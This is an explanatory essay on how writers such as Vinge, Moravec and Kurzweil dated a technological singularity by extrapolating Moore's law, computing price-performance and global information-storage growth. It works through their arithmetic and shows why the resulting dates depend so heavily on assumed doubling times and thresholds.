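# Dating a technological singularity from Moore's law and the growth of information processing: how the method works, why it fails, and the alternatives

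## What is being dated, and the growth curves used to date it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so great that people cannot foresee what comes after it, usually because machines have become more intelligent than their makers. Since the 1990s, a number of writers have tried to predict when it will happen. They usually take a quantity that has grown steadily for decades, such as the amount of computing that a dollar buys, extend its growth into the future, and find the year in which it reaches a chosen level, often an estimate of the computing power of the human brain. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

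Whether the resulting year means anything depends partly on what the writer expects to happen in it, and writers have expected quite different things.

### What the word has meant

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The passage gives no date for the singularity and does not mention intelligent machines.

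The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

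In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's forecast and replaced it with his own. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it (intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improved human biology) and pointed out that all but the biological one depend largely on better hardware. He based his range of years mostly on the steady rate at which hardware had improved for decades. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) still derived the singularity from exponential hardware growth that continues for long enough.

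The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he put the singularity in 2045. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, Vinge had compared the singularity to a black hole, with a future hidden behind it, and Kurzweil extended the metaphor to a broad range of technologies.

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* counts nine meanings of the term, and many writers mix several of them. They include accelerating change in general, technology that speeds up its own development, a crisis of complexity, and the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg thought the major groupings were accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, and the prediction horizon, a point past which nobody can forecast. The prediction horizon depends on the limits of forecasters, so it can't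 be dated from growth records. For estimating a year, it is more useful to distinguish accelerating change, AI that improves itself, and growth that becomes infinite.

Accelerating change is a process, so it has no date until somebody picks a speed that counts as too fast. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. He also described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, so it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong.

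Self-improving AI is closer to an event. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats a short version of the argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that AI systems equal to human researchers take over the work, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The four years start when human-level AI arrives, and the argument does not give a date for that. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model also leaves the starting date open. It counts from when machines reach near-human ability at research, and the time from then to infinity depends on how much money people spend on AI. When Sandberg ran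 the model with computing per dollar initially doubling every four years, the wait was under five years at one level of spending, about 11 years at a tenth of that level, and more than 21 years at a hundredth.

Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in a finite time, but concedes that the laws of physics will probably prevent one in the strict sense. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, but he warns against rejecting the whole idea for that reason. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth formula can likewise mark a year by which some factor outside the formula must alter the growth. This is a forecast of a kind, though that year may be decades away from the arrival of the first superhuman machine.

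### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, originally made a much narrower claim. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but past some point too many chips turn out faulty, so at any given time, some number of components minimizes the cost of each. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he extrapolated this trend for another decade, to 65,000 in 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the article, he based the trend on five data points.

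The forecast held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could last. Annual doubling since 1959 had produced about a 65,000-fold increase, and the famous straight line was the product of several trends. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better design of circuits and devices, much of it from eliminating unused space, and the newest chips had hardly any left. Moore expected design improvements to add only another factor of four and predicted that by the end of the decade a doubling would take two years.

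In both papers, what doubles is the number of components on a chip, not calculations per second or per dollar. The wider meanings probably took hold because shrinking a transistor improves nearly everything about it. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, noted that smaller parts make chips faster and more reliable, reduce their power use and, above all, make each function cheaper. As long as all of these improved together, people could use one name for them. By then, Moore observed, the "law" had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on semi-log paper, on which constant percentage growth looks straight. Eleven years later, Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, found people applying it to nearly any exponential change in technology. Intel's *Press Kit* still states the law in terms of transistors, whose number on a chip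 doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

Many people quote a doubling time of 18 months instead. Hutter, for example, takes Moore's law to mean that computing resources double every year and a half. But Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months". The choice of doubling time greatly affects the calculated date. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which is 20 years at the pace Moore gave in 1965, 30 years at 18 months each, and 40 years at the pace he gave in 1975.

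### Three growth curves

After choosing a quantity X, the forecaster has to choose a curve for its growth. X₀ is the value of X at the start, and X′ is the amount X gains per year. Most of the literature uses one of three rules for X′.

- Exponential growth: X′ = gX, which gives X(t) = X₀e^(gt). The gain is always the same percentage of what already exists, and the doubling time is fixed at 0.693/g.
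- Hyperbolic growth: X′ = gX², which gives X(t) = C/(T − t). The percentage gain rises in step with X itself, and at the date T the formula divides by zero.
- Logistic growth, or the S-curve: X′ = r(K − X)X, which gives X(t) = K/(1 + (K/X₀ − 1)e^(−rKt)). As X nears the ceiling K, the gains shrink towards nothing.

The table shows one example of each. All three start at 1 and initially grow by 5% a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

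| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20.0 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 40 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 100 | 148 | no value | 9.66 |

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals also follow a hyperbola, 4/(4 − t), in which speed reaches twice its starting value after two years, four times after three, and eight times after three and a half. Sandberg treats the exponential and the hyperbola as cases of one rule, X′ = gX^φ, in which X becomes infinite at a finite date whenever φ is greater than 1. That date depends heavily on φ. Starting again from 1 with initial growth of 5% a year, X becomes infinite after 20 years if φ is 2, after 40 years if it is 1.5, and after 200 years if it is 1.1. Some later forecasters estimate T by fitting hyperbolas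 to historical records, so they need to know φ fairly accurately.

An exponential never becomes infinite at a finite date, however high its growth rate. Neither does the "double exponential" that Kurzweil prefers, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg points out that Kurzweil gets this curve by assuming that the resources for computing grow at a steady rate, independently of knowledge. If he had let the growth of knowledge add to those resources, his equations would have become infinite at a finite date. Because they don't, his date of 2045 must have some other basis.

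The exponential and logistic columns pose a different problem, because they are hard to tell apart early on. After 20 years they differ by about 7%, and measurements of technology are seldom precise enough to detect that. The difference grows to a factor of 15 after 100 years.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil does point to a special place on the curve, the knee. He wrote in 2005 that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticeably, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". A blogger replied in a post titled *singularity is near* (2005) that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent bend moves when the scale of the chart changes, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so anyone looking at the chart will think the knee has only just passed.

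The arithmetic supports the blogger's point. If a quantity doubles every two years and its whole history is plotted on ordinary graph paper, with today's value at the top, the line stays in the bottom tenth of the chart until 6.6 years ago and climbs the other nine tenths after that. The bend appears at about 1973 on a chart drawn in 1980 and at about 2013 on one drawn in 2020. On semi-log paper the line is straight and has no bend. A logistic curve does have landmarks, its ceiling and the midpoint where growth is fastest (around year 40 in the table). Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, can therefore define "knee" as roughly the point where an S-curve starts to fall away from the exponential it had resembled, but this only works for growth that will level off.

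In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil concedes most of a similar complaint from Kelly. He takes a network that doubles from 10 million nodes to 20 million, then to 40 and 80 million, and accepts that the curve looks just as it did when the numbers were small. But he says the consequences differ, and at some point in this smooth growth the technologies transform the world. He may well be right, but then what makes that point special is what people can do with 80 million nodes, and he has to learn about that from something other than the curve.

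### Trend, threshold and consequences

A singularity date derived from an exponential depends on a trend, a capacity threshold that comes from outside the trend, and an inference that reaching the threshold would bring the consequences that make the event a singularity. Any of the three can fail while the others hold.

In 1995 Moore gave a good example of a trend that cannot last. The chip industry's sales were about 0.1% of world economic output in 1986, and if growth continued they would reach 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. The arithmetic is sound, and Moore sensibly concluded that the industry's growth would have to slow.

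Thresholds can be just as doubtful. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about the raw computing power of the brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it, while others suspected a gap of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap in 2058. The 46-year difference comes entirely from the threshold, since both dates assume the same trend.

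Vinge himself was careful about inferring consequences from hardware growth. He expected the software to be tricky, with false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Chess illustrates how loosely results can follow computing power. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charts the playing strength of chess programs from the 1980s on, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win 64% of the time. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially over those three decades, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line. To date the first program of world-champion strength, a forecaster in 1985 would have needed to know how many rating points each doubling of computing power adds, which charts of hardware growth didn't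 show.

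## How a hardware trend is turned into a date

Forecasters who extend a hardware trend to a date all do much the same sum, though few of them write it out:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The number of doublings needed to reach the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. Suppose that $1,000 now buys 1/1,024 of the computing power that a forecaster ascribes to the human brain. Reaching the threshold takes ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If each doubling takes two years, $1,000 will buy that much computing power in 20 years.

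Errors in the threshold have a surprisingly small effect on the date. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as the forecaster assumed, the trend has to run for another 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. If it needs a thousand times as much, the delay is about 20 years. These delays are the same whether the original date was ten years away or a hundred.

An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling. If each doubling takes three years instead of two, a 1,024-fold gap closes in 30 years, ten years later than forecast, and a millionfold gap closes in 60 years, 20 years later than forecast. The further away the threshold is, the more an error in the trend matters relative to an error in the threshold.

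### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this calculation for decades. In the early 1970s he was studying computer vision under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, because the mainframe he used was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time.

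In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec put the gap between the computers of the day and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million, and thought it could close in ten years. That would require computing power to double every six months. He expected some of the gain to come from existing electronics that computers did not yet use, which may explain why his estimate was so much more optimistic than any hardware trend would have allowed.

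Twenty years later, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gave the version that people still cite. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well and programmers had written robot vision software that does a similar job. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

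Moravec estimated the computing power that an efficient program would need to do the brain's work. Simulating the brain cell by cell would take more. His estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to imitate a real neuron, because a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed that a program could reproduce the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons without copying each one. He also assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, which nobody had measured.

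Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case the near-even match supports the estimate. But the match is weak evidence, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his calculation from the retina had given a figure ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed about as plausible.

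To get a date, he also had to set a price for the hardware. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass his threshold within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would spend twenty million dollars on one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost. He thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense only once their computing hardware cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching his threshold at that price required a 100-million-fold increase, or 26.6 doublings.

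Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, these rates would close the gap in about 2043, 2030 and 2017 respectively. He settled on the 2020s and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, which required the faster pace of the later years to continue. Engineers were predicting that it would end, but he pointed out that they had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s and chip progress had then sped up.

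Moravec argued that intelligence would follow once the hardware existed, because AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more research groups had to share them. He blamed the field's slow progress in those decades on this lack of computing power. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for reading text and recognizing speech began to work.

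In an exchange carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the pace of AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any AI researcher. If it depends on the median, Hanson said, one could speed up progress greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. The choice shifts the date by about 12 years at the fastest of Moravec's doubling rates and 24 at the slowest, because his figures put the typical AI program and the largest supercomputers of 1998 about a dozen doublings apart.

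### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) reached similar dates from a much broader theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his account, a second feedback makes the growth rate itself grow, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

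Ray Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. A paradigm, his term for a basic method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually exhausts its potential. Engineers then move to a new paradigm with its own S-curve, and he argues that the succession of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

His main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought in constant dollars. The machines span five paradigms:

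- electromechanical calculators, such as the ones that processed the 1890 US census
- computers built from relays
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
- computers built from separate transistors
- integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law applies

Price-performance improved at an increasing pace through all of these changes. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

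Kurzweil could therefore predict that Moore's law would end by 2019 without giving up his forecast. He expected a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional computing, to take over, perhaps with circuits made of carbon nanotubes. This is a serious answer to the objection that the limits of the silicon chip rule out his forecast, because engineers had already replaced the dominant technology four times, each time with a better one. But four cases are not many, so the next replacement might not come in time, and a ten-year gap between paradigms would delay every later date by about ten years.

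Critics often compare technology to a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technological evolution draws on practically unlimited resources: the growing power of its own tools, and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He also thinks computing will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. He does not include money among these resources, although his model depends on exponential growth in spending on computing. Moore had already worked out in 1995 that the chip industry could not keep growing faster than the world economy.

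In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress in general. He estimates that its overall rate doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to get this number by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. His dates for computing depend on price-performance, which people can at least measure, and not on either of these figures.

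### The price of one brain, and of all of them

Kurzweil's model of computing has three parts. The power of a computer of fixed cost, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the computing that people do, which is V multiplied by the amount they spend, N. Spending grows exponentially, at a rate n. In symbols:

V = aW, W′ = bNV, N = e^(nt)

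If spending were constant, knowledge would grow in proportion to itself, and the result would be an ordinary exponential. With growing spending, the solution is W = W₀ exp[(ab/n)(e^(nt) − 1)], a double exponential. The solution printed in the essay simplifies to a different curve, with t² in the exponent, but this does not affect his dates. He takes them from a double exponential that he fitted to the machines on his chart:

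log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2049.

To set the threshold, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, 200 times Moravec's figure. Ten billion brains, his round number for the human race, make 2 × 10²⁶. The fitted curve reaches the level of one brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049.

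The table compares his dates with those that follow if price-performance grows from the same level in 2000 but with a fixed doubling time.

| What $1,000 buys | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2023 | 2034 | 2046 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2056 | 2084 | 2112 |

Kurzweil is right that the threshold matters little on his curve. If his estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the first date would be less than nine years later, and even a billionfold error would delay it to 2047. The doubling time matters much more. At the pace Moore gave in 1975, the price of computing power equal to that of all human brains would not fall to $1,000 until the next century.

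From 2000 on, Kurzweil counts the simple calculations that a neural network performs, which he assumes are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimates that this makes his dates about six years earlier.

### Why 2045

Because this curve never becomes infinite, Kurzweil also needed a threshold for the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed.

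*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil got from this description to a year. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, up from about a hundred billion in 2005. A trillion dollars pays for a billion $1,000 computers, so the hardware produced in one year would be able to perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is about his estimate for all living human brains combined.

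He doesn't count this as the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If annual spending on hardware stays the same, a year's new hardware would then perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose 2045 on this basis.

AI Impacts could find no reason why the events of the mid-2040s would transform the world but those of the early 2030s would not, and suggested that Kurzweil's factor of a billion might make some sense as an upper bound. This seems right. Adding machines with the capacity of the whole human race every year would surely be disruptive if they could do what people do. If they couldn't, it's unclear why a billion times more of the same hardware would help. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compares the computers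 produced in a year with all the brains alive in that year, when he should compare all the computers then in use. This probably makes little difference, since computers only last a few years.

The pace between the two dates is a bigger problem. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second between 2032 and 2045, price-performance has to double 30 times, or about once every five months. But in his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says information technologies double in power about every year, or a billionfold in thirty years. At that rate, price-performance would reach the threshold in the early 2060s.

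He has a partial answer. He estimates that the hardware produced in a year in the early 2030s will perform between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second. He gets the higher figure by assuming that people will use specialized chips and put idle computers to work over the internet. From there, price-performance needs to double only 20 times, or about once every eight months, which is close to what his 2001 formula gives for those years. So 2045 is consistent with the rest of his forecast only if specialized chips and idle computers provide the thousandfold gain and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

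### Why 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on his forecast for software as well as hardware. In the questions and answers, he uses a rounder figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain and expects that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. He expects effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* (2008) repeats this schedule, with hardware around 2020 and software by 2029, allowing nine years for its development.

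In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain by scanning it in detail and copying its methods. According to AI Impacts, he thought this would happen in time because brain research was growing exponentially too. The resolution of scanning tools and the size of the databases were both doubling about once a year, and researchers were quick to turn new data into working models.

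Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project. Critics pointed out early on that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, yet the fifteen-year project finished slightly ahead of schedule. The critics had extended the current rate of progress in a straight line, which is the mistake he warns against. But the genome has a known length, so anyone could calculate how many doublings of sequencing speed the project needed. Nobody knows how much brain data is enough to write the software of intelligence, or what fraction of it researchers already have, so the number of doublings still needed can't be calculated. AI Impacts makes the related complaint that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress.

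The language models of the 2020s owe little to brain scans. Their developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had mentioned something like this in 2001 as another possible route. He predicted that computers would be able to read on their own in the second decade of the century and could then work through all of the world's literature. If AI does reach human level in 2029, his date will have been right even though brain scanning, the route he mainly expected, contributed little.

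### Kurzweil's best case

The best argument for Kurzweil's method is that it does not require him to predict any particular invention. He concedes that nobody can say which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares computing to a gas, in which the path of a single molecule is practically unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics describe the behaviour of the whole very accurately. Similarly, computing is the work of a great many competing people, and their combined output has followed a fairly smooth curve through two world wars and several changes of technology. Predicting that a specific technique will fail therefore does not refute him.

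Kurzweil's law has weaker support than the gas laws. Physicists can explain why averaging over molecules works and have tested the gas laws under many conditions, whereas Kurzweil's law is a curve fitted to 49 machines from one century of one civilization. The curve is still better evidence than most forecasters had in 2001, and the straight-line forecasts he criticizes would have been poor predictors of progress in computing throughout its history.

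He also bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it could not tell it from a human. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted" and setting 2045 as the year when humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, also describes 2029 as a date he has repeatedly predicted.

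Kurzweil reaffirmed both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Penguin, its publisher, summarizes the forecast as AI that exceeds human intelligence by the end of the decade, followed by a singularity in 2045, when people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. In 2005 he gave a figure of a billion for 2045. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, since the earlier one compared the machine intelligence produced in a year with that of the whole human race. But if they do, the threshold is now a thousand times lower, which on his 2001 curve should bring the date forward by about seven years, yet he still gives 2045.

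## How growth in stored and processed information is turned into a date

Some forecasters apply the same calculation to information instead of the price of computing. They add up how much data the world's devices can store, or how many instructions they can carry out, and project the growth forward until the total passes a natural benchmark, such as the information in the DNA of every living thing. These totals cover all kinds of devices, from supercomputers to video cassettes, so they don't depend on which machine the forecaster picks, but they are much harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip.

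### Counting the world's information

The most thorough count is by Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, which covers 60 analog and digital technologies, including books, hard disks, televisions and mobile phones, from 1986 to 2007. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, explain the method and slightly revise the results. For most technologies, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of each one. The same film takes up fewer bytes in a modern format than in an old one, so they converted all content into the bytes it would occupy under the best compression available in 2007. They measured computing in instructions per second and made no allowance for better software.

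| | Amount in 2007 | Annual growth, 2011 paper | Annual growth, revised | Doubling time at revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second | 58% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes a year | 28% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Storage | 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes | 23% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10²¹ bytes a year | 6% | 7% | 10 years |

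Broadcasting grew about as fast as the world economy, and computing about ten times as fast. The computing power of chips inside other devices, such as graphics processors and the controllers in cars and microwave ovens, grew even faster, by 86% a year. General-purpose computers' share of the computing power in the inventory fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

The computing figures are easy to turn into a date by comparing them with the human brain. Hilbert and López, quoted in Mother Jones (2011), put the maximum number of nerve impulses in one brain at 10¹⁷ per second. If one computer instruction counts as one nerve impulse, the world's general-purpose computers matched one brain in 1999 and 64 brains in 2007. If their capacity kept growing by 61% a year, by about 2046 they would match the brains of the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007. That is almost exactly when Kurzweil expects the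 singularity, but the agreement is a coincidence. Including embedded chips brings the date forward to about 2032, and nobody has shown that an instruction is equivalent to a nerve impulse.

### More devices or better devices

The total amount of information stored or processed can grow because people own more devices or because each device improves. These two kinds of growth will continue differently, so it matters which one produced the trend. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more ...*, separated growth in the number of devices from improvements in hardware and in compression. The table gives the average annual growth from each source between 1986 and 2007. The sources multiply, so storage grew by a factor of about 1.25 a year (1.046 × 1.080 × 1.110).

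| | More devices | Better hardware | Better compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4.6% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8.1% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 27.9% |
| Broadcasting | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| General-purpose computing | 8% | 49% | not measured | 61% |

The number of storage devices per person stopped growing around 2000, at a little over 20. In *Martin Hilbert on the world's information capacity* (2014), Hilbert told the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser that the spread of devices follows an S-curve, while the technology in them improves exponentially. Capacity can therefore keep growing after everyone has a phone, but the spread of devices no longer adds to that growth.

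Compression has a limit too, because no method can shrink a file below the information it contains. From 2000 to 2007, compression provided all of the growth in storage, adding 38% a year while the number of devices and their average raw capacity both fell slightly. People were replacing analog video cassettes with compressed digital files, a change they can make only once, and by 2007, 94% of storage was digital. The 25% average therefore describes a period of conversion from analog to digital. It might be too high or too low for the decades that followed, because the conversion was nearly complete but the hardware in digital storage devices was improving by 33% a year.

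The inventory ends in 2007. In *Information & Communication Quantity*, Hilbert describes his later series, which runs to 2014, as an extrapolation. He told Muehlhauser that two people did the original count and lacked the resources to continue it. The storage totals that forecasters take from this work for years after 2007 are therefore projections.

### When digital storage would overtake DNA

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, compare digital storage with all the DNA on Earth. They regard digital information as a new replicator, something that, like a gene, copies itself or is copied by others, and spreads or dies out depending on how well it is copied. Life has changed how it stores and copies information several times, for example when DNA took over from RNA and when people began to use language. They think the merging of biological and digital information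 is another such change, and they connect it with the technological singularity.

Their benchmark is the DNA in all the cells on Earth, estimated at 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs. A byte can encode four base pairs, so this is equivalent to 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes. They put digital storage in 2014 at 5 × 10²¹ bytes, extrapolating from the 2007 inventory. To match the DNA, storage would have to grow by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁵, or 51 doublings, which they expect to take about 110 years at growth of 30–38% a year.

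Only the top of their range gives 110 years. The calculation used for hardware dates produces the following crossings:

| Annual growth in storage | Source of the rate | Years after 2014 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | All storage, 2011 paper | 172 | 2186 |
| 25% | All storage, revised | 159 | 2173 |
| 30% | Low end of Gillings and colleagues' range | 135 | 2149 |
| 38% | High end of their range | 110 | 2124 |
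| 58% | Digital storage alone, 1986–2007 | 78 | 2092 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Gillings and colleagues say digital information will overtake the biosphere's within a century, which requires growth of about 43% a year. They also write in the abstract that digital information "has reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere", although by their own figures the biosphere holds more than a quadrillion times as much.

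The length of the extrapolation is a bigger worry. Storage doubled about seven times between 1986 and 2007, and the forecast requires another 51 doublings. By then a population of ten billion would have about 10²⁷ bytes per person, or a quadrillion one-terabyte drives, and it is hard to see what people would use that much storage for.

The benchmark also consists mostly of copies, because nearly every cell in a body contains the same genome and the estimate counts it again for each cell. Counting each person's genome only once gives about 10¹⁹ bytes for all of humanity, a level the world's storage devices passed around 1991. Counting copies is reasonable for Gillings and colleagues' purposes, since the number of copies shows how successful a replicator is. But they give no reason to expect anything in particular to happen in the year of the crossing, and they believe the transition has already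 begun. Treating that year as the date of a singularity would therefore take a separate argument.

### A power shortage or a plateau

Gillings and colleagues concede that the growth can't continue without more energy or a major innovation. In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor to achieve the point of technological singularity*, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) makes this his main objection to Kurzweil. "Noosphere" is a term from the 1920s for the sphere of human thought, which he identifies with the internet. He assumes that the internet stored 1,000 exabytes (10²¹ bytes) in 2013 and used 2% of the world's electricity, the output of 30 nuclear power stations. He expects exponential data growth to raise that share to 66% (990 stations) in 2045 and 100% (1,500 stations) by about 2062. He concludes that a singularity in the near future is impossible with current technology.

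His figures do not support this conclusion. Even taken at face value, they put the limit 17 years after Kurzweil's date of 2045, although a world that gives two-thirds of its electricity to the internet is hardly plausible. They also have electricity demand rising linearly, by 30 power stations a year, while the data doubles every year and grows four-billion-fold by 2045. For both to be true, the electricity needed per byte would have to fall by a factor of about 130 million, so the figures do not describe current technology.

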